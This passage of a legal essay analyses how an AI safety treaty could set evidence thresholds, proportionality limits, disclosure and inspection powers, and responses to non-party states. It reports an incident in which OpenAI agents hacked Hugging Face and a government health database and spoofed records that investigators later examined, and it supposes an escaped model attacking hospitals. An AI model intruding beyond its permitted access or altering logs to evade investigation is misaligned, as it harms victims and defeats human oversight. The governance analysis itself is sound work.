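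Courts are wary of such opinions. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice refused to treat as evidence witnesses' opinions on the probability of facts they did not know directly. It would give a qualified scientist more freedom to offer an opinion, but it would still ask what the estimate was based on. The same caution applies to people close to the facts. One of the METR report's investigators later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face breach was "a major warning shot". She presented this as a personal view, and a tribunal would give it less weight than the report's findings.

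The surveys show that many qualified people take the risk of extinction seriously. Under *EC–Hormones*, a government may act in good faith on a minority opinion from respected scientists, so the surveys can support national legislation or a decision to negotiate a treaty. But they cannot show that a particular developer's model creates a particular risk.

### Disclosure, inspection and a halt

If an AI treaty adopted the thresholds that the case law suggests for a request for information, a temporary pause and a lasting halt, inspection would come between a request and a pause. It would be used when documents could not resolve a suspicion, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's special inspections.

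| Evidence | Disclosure | Inspection | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's cyber capabilities | Enough | Enough if OpenAI withheld the full results | A pause if the model were about to go on sale with safeguards that had failed |
| Anthropic's biological findings | Enough | Arguable, most strongly for Mythos 5 | Not enough |
| Hugging Face incident | Enough | Enough | Arguable for a pause during the attack; not enough for a lasting halt |
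| UN panel's reports | Enough for a general reporting duty | Not enough | Not enough |
| Estimates of extinction | Some support for a general reporting duty | Not enough | Not enough |

The Hugging Face incident gives the best grounds for inspection because so much of what happened depended on how OpenAI had set up its network and trained its models. A written answer from the company would not show whether it had fixed either. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

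Whether the evidence would justify requiring a pause is harder to decide. The attack was under way and could have spread, but the damage Hugging Face reported was neither catastrophic nor clearly irreversible. OpenAI nonetheless paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards and held back a large run until 28 August. A developer that stops its own work on this evidence would struggle to argue that an international body acted unreasonably by requiring a similar pause. But OpenAI could choose to be more cautious than the law required, and it ended the pause once it had new safeguards in place.

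No published evidence would support a lasting halt to any particular model. OpenAI reports that safeguards short of a halt work for Astra, and anyone seeking a halt would have to show that they do not. That is difficult for outsiders because OpenAI designed the safeguards, tested them and chose which results to publish.

### Evidence in the developers' hands

The UN panel reports that companies largely design the tests of their own models and that government experts mostly receive the data developers choose to share, so confidence in safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". A treaty that required proof of danger before disclosure would therefore give developers a reason to withhold data.

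The Hugging Face breach became public because the victim, Hugging Face, reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no outsider would have had a reason to ask what they had done. A test result showing that a model can help with a pathogen has no victim to report it until somebody uses the model.

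Outside investigators can reduce the problem only as far as their access allows. OpenAI asked for the METR review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The published report gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but this still leaves out May, when the behaviour emerged. The investigators state that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, and the investigators themselves relied on OpenAI to show them the relevant records.

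The records may also be unreliable. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. Courts usually value records made at the time of an event, but here the agents under investigation could interfere with them. A treaty would need to require logs that the models cannot alter and that must be preserved as soon as anyone reports an incident.

Evidence of a risk may be available only through disclosure, which justifies a low threshold for requiring disclosure, but specific accusations should still have to meet some threshold. Otherwise a rival could treat the lack of evidence as grounds for suspicion and demand anything. A treaty could base that threshold on facts that outsiders can learn. Victims can report intrusions, employees can report test results, and one developer's findings can be grounds for asking about another's model. If Anthropic finds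 that a model of a certain ability needs protections against biological misuse, a secretariat could reasonably ask the developer of an equally capable model what its own tests showed.

Triggers that depend on published evidence fall hardest on the developers that publish the most. OpenAI and Anthropic provided much of the evidence that would justify questioning them, while a company that released no test results would give state B nothing to cite. A routine duty to report test results for every model above a computing threshold would avoid this problem, because it would apply whether or not a developer publishes its results and whether or not anyone suspects danger.

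## Proportionality: how far disclosure and oversight may go

Evidence that justifies a question about an AI model does not justify every way of getting the answer. In the hypothetical case, state B could ask for a summary of the tests, send experts to repeat them or demand a copy of the model, at increasing cost to state A and its developer. Lawyers judge such choices by proportionality, which has three tests:

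- suitability: the measure can advance its aim;
- necessity: no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as well;
- balance: the harm the measure does is not excessive compared with the good it does.

If B feared that the model helped people make pathogens and demanded the developer's payroll records, the demand would fail the suitability test. A demand for a complete copy of the model would fail the necessity test if B's experts could learn as much by testing it on the developer's computers. A two-year halt over a minor doubt would fail the balance test even if nothing shorter could settle the doubt.

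### Where the tests bind

Proportionality binds the EU's institutions in everything they do, so a developer could invoke it against the European Commission's powers under the AI Act. European courts give regulators some freedom to act on incomplete evidence. In *Toolex* (2000), the Court of Justice let Sweden ban an industrial solvent even though researchers could not establish the exposure level at which it became seriously dangerous. Druzin and colleagues also cite the Commission's 2000 guidance, under which proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". But in *Artegodan* (2002), the EU's lower court annulled the Commission's order to withdraw slimming drugs, partly because no new scientific data supported it, even though the court gave public health precedence over economic interests.

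*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) matters more for an AI treaty because it concerned an aim that nobody disputed. An EU directive made telecommunications companies keep records of nearly everyone's calls and messages for at least six months, to help investigators fight terrorism and other serious crime. The Court of Justice accepted that the aim was very important and that the records were useful, but it annulled the directive because it covered people with no connection to crime and set few limits on who could see the records. By the same reasoning, the importance of preventing a catastrophe would not by itself make a particular inspection necessary.

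Human rights law applies similar tests to searches. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence, and allows only interference that is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to a lawyer's office in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), though it said governments might have more latitude with business premises than with homes. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it found a violation after inspectors investigating collusion between construction companies entered 56 firms without a judge's warrant and took several thousand documents. The equivalent right in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects only individuals, so a developer's staff could invoke it but the company could not.

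In trade law, a government may restrict imports if the restriction is "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos, arguing that France could have required safe handling instead. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the ban because safe handling would have left some of the risk that France wanted to eliminate. A challenger therefore cannot defeat a measure by proposing an alternative that would achieve less protection than the government has chosen. The Appellate Body also accepts necessity more readily when the interest being protected is more important, and it treated human life as the most important interest.

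No general rule of international law requires every treaty power to pass these tests. States can agree to more intrusive powers than a court would allow a government to impose, and they have done so for nuclear and chemical plants. But their consent does not remove their other obligations. A European government that admitted treaty inspectors to a developer's offices would still have to answer to the European Court of Human Rights, and most governments would also have to comply with their own constitutions.

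Druzin and colleagues instead use proportionality against AI development itself. A killing can violate the right to life if it is disproportionate to its purpose, and they argue that no purpose, medical or military, could justify losing control of AI and causing human extinction. They are clearly right about that outcome, but a government deciding whether to allow a training run faces only a risk of it, and cannot weigh that risk against anything without some idea of its size.

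### Eight billion lives and an unknown probability

The usual way to weigh a risk is to multiply the harm by its probability:

expected lives saved per year = population × yearly probability of extinction × share of the risk removed

Suppose the chance that AI causes human extinction is 1 in 10,000 each year, and a measure removes a tenth of that risk. With 8 billion people alive, the measure saves 80,000 expected lives a year, about twice the number of people who die on American roads. Most people would accept a lot of inspection for that. The result changes completely with the assumed probability:

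| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in a million | 800 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.8 |

Nobody can verify which row is correct. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', a difference that would reduce 80,000 expected lives saved to about 10,000. At 1 in a billion, the measure saves less than one expected life a year, which would hardly justify even minor costs such as inspectors' travel.

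At the other extreme, Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be inconsistent with how governments manage other dangers, such as nuclear power, where strict rules apply to risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. If the 10 per cent figure is right, removing a tenth of the risk would save 80 million lives in expectation, and few intrusions would seem excessive. But the figure comes from opinion, so the comparison supports strict rules only for someone who already accepts it.

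A lower probability does not necessarily limit the argument either, because an advocate can raise the stakes by counting the future people whom extinction would prevent from existing. If there would be a thousand trillion of them, a 1 in a billion chance of extinction amounts to a million expected lives lost. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the problem that a tiny probability of a large enough loss outweighs every ordinary consideration. In law, it would mean that a government could justify searching every laboratory and reading every researcher's messages by describing a terrible enough outcome.

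### Limits on the calculation

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum of evidence before anyone multiplies a risk's probability by its severity. Under *EC–Hormones*, a risk must be ascertainable, though it need not reach a particular size. The severity of a pandemic can then count in favour of a stronger measure if B has credible test results about a particular model, but not if B has only the thought that any model might be dangerous. A small risk can be real even if nobody has evidence of it, as someone who takes expected value seriously will object, but a court cannot tell such a risk from an invented one.

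The calculation should also count only the risk that the measure removes. Suppose A's developer accounts for a fifth of the yearly risk, and the rival in state C would recreate half of that share if A halted the work. The halt then removes a tenth of the total risk, so its benefit should not be counted as the whole value of preventing extinction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before someone else did.

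Necessity limits the choice of means even when the stakes are high. Druzin and colleagues point out that Cass Sunstein, whose anti-catastrophe principle allows precautions against the worst outcomes, still expects regulators to choose the least costly way of achieving their goal. The less costly measure must be effective, however, or the necessity test would favour doing almost nothing. The result of the test can also change as technology improves. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require all but the smallest clusters of AI chips to be in declared, monitored facilities, because current chips lack the security features needed for reliable remote monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips. The drafters think the missing features might take two to five years to develop, so requiring those owners to move their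 chips might meet the necessity test today but no longer meet it in 2031.

For that reason, an intrusive measure should have an expiry date. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a pause has no fixed time limit and lasts until the treaty's technical body deems it safe to continue. A body that feared blame for a disaster would have a strong reason to keep waiting. If the pause expired after 30 days unless the body gave reasons for renewing it, the body would at least have to look at the evidence again. But an expiry date could encourage a developer to withhold data until the deadline passed, so the treaty should extend the pause automatically for as long as the developer refused to cooperate.

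Finally, the calculation should count the benefits that people lose through delay. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whose argument Druzin and colleagues discuss, considers AI's benefits certain and its existential danger speculative, and so opposes regulating AI for existential risk at present. Part of his argument has force even for people who take the danger seriously. Suppose a one-year halt delays a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year. If the halt removes a tenth of a 1 in 10,000 risk, it saves 80,000 expected lives, fewer than the 100,000 lost through the delay. If the risk is 1 in 5,000, the halt saves 160,000 expected lives, which exceeds the loss, but nobody can tell those two probabilities apart.

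A result this close might favour the halt, because people could resume medical research afterwards but could not recover from extinction. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also includes exceptions for medical technology and permits research on specific applications such as drug discovery, to reduce the loss from delay. Still, the calculation is too close to support a long halt by itself. It supports disclosure much more strongly, because disclosure delays almost nothing.

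### Trade secrets

Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect business information that is secret, valuable because it is secret and subject to reasonable precautions. It protects this information against people who obtain or use it by dishonest commercial means. A regulator that demands test results for a safety review is not using such means, so TRIPS does not prevent a disclosure power. The article's rules on new medicines and farm chemicals also provide a useful model. If a government requires a company to submit valuable test data before selling such a product, it must protect the data from unfair commercial use. It must also keep the data confidential, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has otherwise prevented unfair use.

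An AI treaty could copy this rule for evaluations. In the hypothetical case, the treaty's secretariat could receive the full results and tell B whether the model gave novices significant help with a pathogen, without revealing how the developer had trained the model. If the danger became urgent, the secretariat could disclose what B needed to protect its population.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require more disclosure, since its technical body would see all the training code and data for runs above the monitoring threshold. Inspectors would work under supervision, with a record of who looked at what, and could not take data or storage devices away. Yet the same article lets the technical body demand copies of the model, including the finished version. Although a rival could learn a great deal from the training code, anyone who stole the finished model could use it directly. To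 satisfy the necessity test, the drafters would have to explain why the technical body could not test the model where it is held.

### Military secrets

Governments usually protect military secrets through a treaty exception that they apply themselves. Article 73 of TRIPS, for example, does not require a member to provide information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If an AI treaty copied those words, a government could withhold almost any result about cyberattacks or pathogens, which are the results other governments most need.

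A narrower exception would require A to say what kind of information it was withholding and to offer another way to answer the question. Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. For AI, an evaluator with a security clearance might run the tests and report only whether the model passed an agreed threshold. The Paris Declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands, makes a similar compromise by committing its signatories to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations. It does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive.

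Governments will also accept more exposure if they fear the alternative more. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggested that states would tolerate less of a burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority, but that this difference might shrink as the danger became more pressing. The incidents and declarations of 2026 have probably narrowed the difference, though the United States still rejects international control.

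### Privacy

Inspecting a frontier model can expose two groups of people. The larger group is people whose information is in the training data or in conversations with the model. Scher and colleagues list health records, banking data and other personal information among the things their access rules should protect. An evaluator testing whether a model can help with pathogens rarely needs any of this, so a treaty could require developers to remove or mask it first. An investigation into whether somebody has already misused the model is harder to conduct without user records. In that case, the secretariat could request only conversations that the developer's filters had flagged, which would avoid the indiscriminate collection that the Court of Justice rejected in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

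Scher and colleagues also suggest overseeing researchers to verify their draft's ban on certain research. They would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or work in related fields, monitor their employment, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Interviewing a few hundred people with access to dangerous methods might be proportionate, but tracking the careers of all 70,000 conference attendees, most of whom will never work on superintelligence, would be difficult to defend in a European court.

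### Gathering the secrets in one place

Some oversight would increase the danger it is meant to reduce. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, a second copy at an international agency would give thieves another place to steal it from.

Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their model to a thief in a given year. If an agency with equally good security holds copies of all ten, each model's chance of theft rises to about 2 per cent, and a thief who broke into the agency would obtain every model at once. Such thefts could endanger lives, so a government that counted only the developers' commercial losses would overestimate how many lives oversight might save.

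Scher and colleagues require "robust security practices" of their technical body. The Paris Declaration proposes a much milder kind of collection, a public repository that could include testing methods and stress test results. This material would help poorer countries evaluate models. But a detailed account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would also show others how to defeat them, so the repository should leave out any method that still works.

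A safer arrangement would keep each model on its developer's computers and have evaluators test it there. The secretariat would store only the evaluators' conclusions and a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluators could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer had released the model they tested.

### Searches under the US Constitution

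Many frontier developers are American, so the US Constitution would affect almost any AI treaty that the United States joined. A treaty cannot free the American government from constitutional limits, as four justices of the Supreme Court explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Those limits include the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that government safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a business that refused them, but that a judge could issue one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a violation.

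Congress applied the same distinction to foreign inspectors in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which is in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". It then needs one of two warrants:

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
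| Warrant | Administrative | Criminal |
| What the government must show | The plant is subject to inspection, and the selection followed the convention's procedures | Probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act |
| Role of the foreign accuser | None | Its evidence or reasons go to the judge |
| Limits | For most industrial plants, no more than two inspections a year at each site | The warrant must list the areas, documents and computers that inspectors may examine |

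Once a judge has approved an inspection, it is unlawful to obstruct it wilfully.

An AI statute could use administrative warrants for routine checks of large data centres, because a computing threshold is a neutral way of choosing sites. An inspection based on B's suspicion would be harder to authorise. The leaked report may show that the model is dangerous, but a judge applying the chemical rule would want probable cause to believe that somebody had broken the law. Congress would therefore first have to prohibit such a model or require safeguards on it.

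Two other features of the chemical statute would cause trouble if Congress copied them. First, inspectors may not examine research, personnel or financial data unless the convention requires it. A chemical inspector can often do without research data, but a developer's research records may be an AI evaluator's main evidence. Second, the President may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention gives a host no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so refusing one would breach the treaty even though American law allows it.

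The U.S. Code also forbids sending samples from these inspections to a laboratory abroad. An equivalent rule for copies of AI models would conflict with the draft by Scher and colleagues, but it would allow testing on the developer's premises.

### Bond v. United States

*Bond v. United States* (2014) tested how far Congress can go in carrying out a treaty. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the car, letterbox and door handle of a woman who had an affair with her husband. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which makes it a crime to use a chemical weapon.

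The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Most of the justices avoided the constitutional question by interpreting the statute narrowly. They found that Congress had not clearly shown that it wanted a law about chemical warfare to cover a local assault. Three justices would have held that the Constitution did not allow this use of the statute. The majority left in place *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which allows Congress to pass laws to implement a valid treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power.

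Bond's case is a smaller obstacle to an AI treaty than people sometimes suggest, because training and selling frontier models is a national and international business that Congress could probably regulate through its commerce power without relying on the treaty. Following that case, a court might decide that Congress did not mean a statute enacted to prevent human extinction to punish a student who accidentally exceeded a computing limit, even if the wording covered the student. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating exactly which models and activities the statute covers.

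### Compelled disclosure and free speech

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of powerful AI models to report safety test results to the federal government. Officials had mostly used the Act's power to demand information for one-off surveys of defence industries, and critics questioned whether it allowed continuous reporting. President Trump revoked the order before a court could decide that question.

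A disclosure law must also satisfy the First Amendment, because an order to publish information compels a company to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts may apply:

- strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate what someone must say, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws survive it;
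- the *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a law that is no more extensive than necessary;
- the *Zauderer* test, the most lenient, allows rules that require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the burden is reasonable.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, is the main test case. Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) asked a federal court to block the law, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that he thought the law probably regulated commercial speech because it helps customers choose between models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and Sokhansanj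 and Arnold note his warning that xAI might still win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical at a hearing on 18 November. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

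The Ninth Circuit's 9 November decision on California's climate laws is the best indication of what an AI treaty could require. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the court voted two to one to let California make large companies disclose emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court thought the state probably could not make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or their financial risks from climate change. Reporting those risks required predictions and subjective judgments.

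On this reasoning, a law that required a developer to state how much computing it had used, or how its model had scored on a given test, would be relatively safe from legal challenge. A duty to publish an opinion on how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe would be much more vulnerable. This is a problem for a treaty justified by catastrophic risk, because the information most relevant to that risk is the hardest to compel. A treaty could avoid much of the problem by requiring developers to report facts and leaving predictions to the secretariat.

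A court might also apply strict scrutiny to disclosure duties that cover a model still in training, because nobody can buy the model yet and information about it may therefore not count as commercial speech. The catastrophic-risk justification would then help, since preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, but the government would still have to show that the duty was narrow. A confidential report to a regulator would be easier to defend than publication, but it could still fail. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online companies to assess their products' risks to children, even though the companies would have given those assessments only to the state.

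### Trade secrets and research in American courts

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, which can include trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company could have a claim if the government had promised confidentiality and then disclosed its secrets, but not if the law already allowed the disclosure when the company submitted the data. Congress could therefore reduce the compensation the government might owe under an AI treaty by stating in advance which information would go to foreign inspectors.

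xAI made a similar claim against California's training-data law. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the judge accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found the company's arguments too general, because it had not shown how its own data differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. The claim could become stronger on a better record, especially for models that developers released before the law existed. Information about a model's design would also be easier to present as a trade secret than a summary of its data.

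A ban on research would be the hardest part of an AI treaty to reconcile with the First Amendment. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties could not publish or teach banned research. They cite the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private, but acknowledge that whether the rule is constitutional remains unresolved. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled.

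### Matching the powers to the hypothetical case

The table below applies the three tests to the powers that B might want to use. B needs more evidence for more intrusive powers, so stopping the work requires more proof than looking at it. The 84-hour limit comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the other periods are suggestions. With only the leaked report, B could obtain the test results but not an inspection or a halt.

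| Power | Evidence needed | Safeguards | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | None about the developer; the run exceeds a computing threshold | Facts only, without code or data | Permanent duty; parties review the threshold every year |
| Incident report | A safeguard has failed in a way that could cause serious harm abroad | Parties may not treat the notice as evidence of a breach | Within 72 hours of discovery, then updates until the danger ends |
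| Full test results | Reasonable grounds for suspicion, such as a detailed leaked report | Results go to the secretariat; A must give reasons for withholding anything | 14 days to reply; the secretariat deletes the data when it closes the case |
| Independent evaluation | Missing or unreliable results, or results that indicate a dangerous capability | Neutral experts test the model on the developer's computers, and no copy leaves | 30 days, renewable once with reasons |
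| Site inspection | A specific suspicion that documents and tests cannot resolve | Managed access, and a warrant where national law requires one | Up to 84 hours; another inspection needs new evidence |
| Temporary pause | Credible evidence of imminent and irreversible harm | Covers only the dangerous activity; the developer gets a hearing within days | 30 days, unless an evaluation supports an extension or the developer refuses to cooperate |
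| Lasting halt | A finding, from tests of this model, that the danger is serious and lesser safeguards have failed or would not work | Appeal to an independent tribunal; exceptions for uses shown to be safe | Review every six months; ends when adequate safeguards exist |

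## Whether catastrophic risk justifies action against states that do not consent

State C hosts a rival developer and has stayed outside the treaty, so it owes the parties no notices, test results or access. If one country can put all the others at risk, a treaty it can refuse to join controls that risk poorly. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that a halt to AI development must extend to every country. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other states into the agreement or "sufficiently suppress" their AI development.

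Suppose a former employee of the developer in state C reports that the company is training a model more capable than the one in state A, with few safeguards against biological misuse. State B writes to C's government, which does not answer.

### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind a member state without asking for its consent again, because the state agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined the UN (Article 25 of the UN Charter). If the Council determines under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace", it can order economic sanctions or authorise force. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties, so a trade agreement would not protect the state from sanctions.

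The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In *Tadić* (1995), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called it more of a political concept than a legal one, though the Council must respect the UN's purposes and principles. The Council has acted on several dangers that resemble parts of the AI problem:

| Resolution | Danger | What the Council asked for | Weakness as a precedent for AI |
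|---|---|---|---|
| 687 (1991) | Iraq's weapons programmes | Declarations, inspectors and destruction of weapons | Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and lost a war |
| 1540 (2004) | Weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists and other private actors | Criminal laws and export controls in every state | No inspections |
| 1737 (2006) | Iran's nuclear programme | A halt to uranium enrichment | Iran kept enriching uranium |
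| 2177 (2014) | Ebola in West Africa | Medical help and an end to travel bans | Requests only, and the affected states wanted help |

Resolution 1540 is the broadest of these. The Council adopted it after investigators exposed a network that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had used to sell nuclear technology. The resolution has no expiry date and applies to every state, including those that have not joined the weapons treaties. It may already cover part of C's case. States must control technology that could help someone design a biological weapon if a multilateral arrangement or national control list covers it. If C's own list included AI models with such capabilities, B could argue that C already had a duty to control them.

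Resolution 2177 shows that a threat to the peace does not require a weapon or a hostile government. But Ebola had already killed more than 2,500 people when the Council acted. Treating a predicted catastrophe as a threat to the peace would go further, although the Council did something similar in Resolution 1540, which concerned attacks that had mostly not happened.

India and Pakistan were among the states that objected in 2004 to the Council acting as a legislature. General rules normally bind a state because it accepted them, and a body of 15 members is a poor substitute for a treaty conference. Supporters could reply that the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, with Pakistan's vote, and that nearly every state has since reported on how it implements the resolution. The objection would be stronger for AI, because Resolution 1540 built on treaties that most states had already joined,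 and frontier models have no such treaty. A decision about C alone would largely avoid the objection, since the Council would be responding to a particular situation.

The veto is a greater obstacle. A decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A permanent member may even veto sanctions against itself, because the Charter's duty to abstain covers only the peaceful settlement of disputes. If C were the United States, China or a close ally of either, the Council could not act. If C were a smaller country whose developer alarmed both powers, agreement would be possible, as it was for years on sanctions against North Korea.

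### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council held its first two formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting France convened in September 2026 as the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit. This argument is cautious because it connects AI to weapons the Council already deals with and does not depend on the risk of extinction.

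Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that AI misuse and loss of control were both grave enough to be important questions for it, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). But he suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

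The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said the Council and similar bodies should be sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted technology companies to accept regulation by law, but also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). The meeting ended without an international agreement, RMF24 reported.

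On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics in June. Unlike the Hugging Face breach, that intrusion crossed a border and affected a government. The United States would still have vetoed any Council decision that Australia sought against it.

### State of necessity

If the Council does not act, B might break a rule and plead necessity. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, this defence has strict conditions:

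- the act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- it does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community;
- the rule that the state broke does not exclude the defence;
- the state did not contribute to the situation.

Necessity excuses what state B does, but it does not oblige state C to do anything. For example, it could excuse B for blocking C's cloud services in breach of a trade agreement, but C could still refuse to let inspectors in. B might also have to pay compensation, and it would have to comply with the agreement again once the danger had passed.

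The Commission's best example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Oil was pouring into the sea and attempts to salvage the ship had failed. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested, although the ship lay outside British waters.

*Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997) is closer to the AI problem because it concerned a predicted danger. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, fearing for its wetlands and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough. A distant peril can be imminent, but only if the evidence at the time establishes that it is certain and inevitable. Hungary's evidence did not establish this,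 and Hungary had other ways to respond, such as treating the water. It had also helped cause the situation it complained of.

Extinction from AI is as grave as a peril can be, but the case for necessity fails because the peril must also be imminent. Most experts who warn of extinction do not consider it certain, or even probable. Under the Commission's articles on prevention, the severity of a harm can make up for its low probability, but under necessity it cannot. B would also struggle to show that its act was the only way to protect itself. If B blocked C's cloud services, C's developer could keep training, so the block might not protect B at all.

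Under the Commission's commentary, a peril can qualify despite some uncertainty about the future if it is "clearly established" on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Better evidence could therefore change the answer in two situations. The more likely one is a specific emergency. Suppose C's model had escaped and was attacking hospitals in B from a server in C, and C's government refused to switch the server off. B could then plausibly claim that disabling it remotely was the only way to stop a peril already under way, as long as the server did not also run C's hospitals. The other is a scientific result showing why a certain kind of system would escape control and cause disaster, tested well enough that informed scientists no longer disputed it. Such a result would meet the Court's standard for distant perils, but none exists.

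A would find the last condition harder to meet than B would, because A, like C, hosts a frontier developer. C could argue that competition from A had pushed C's developer to hurry. Only a substantial contribution to the risk would defeat the plea, so this argument would be weak against a country with no AI industry.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, but is lawful because that state broke the law first. For example, B might suspend an aviation agreement with C until C investigated its developer. The measure must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible and aimed at making C comply. It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. B must normally call on C to comply and offer to negotiate before acting.

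B therefore has to identify a breach by C, and ignoring a treaty that C never joined is not a breach. C may have breached the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm if it received a detailed warning about its developer and did nothing. If C broke no obligation, B's countermeasure is itself a breach, even if B believed that C had broken one.

B must also be entitled to respond. If C's failure specially affected B, B could take countermeasures as an injured state. If B relied only on the common interest of all states, its right to take countermeasures would be unsettled, because Article 54 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility leaves that question open. In 2001, the Commission found too little state practice to support such a right for non-injured states. There has been more practice since, such as Western governments' freezing of about $300 billion in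 Russian central bank reserves after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But states remain divided. In 2019, Estonia argued that states could take countermeasures to support a victim of a cyberattack, while France rejected collective countermeasures.

Much of the pressure B might want to apply needs no such justification. A government may refuse visas, end voluntary aid or recall its ambassador without breaking any obligation. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that cutting aid and imposing a trade embargo did not violate the customary rule against intervention, though the embargo breached a treaty between the two countries.

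### Force and self-defence

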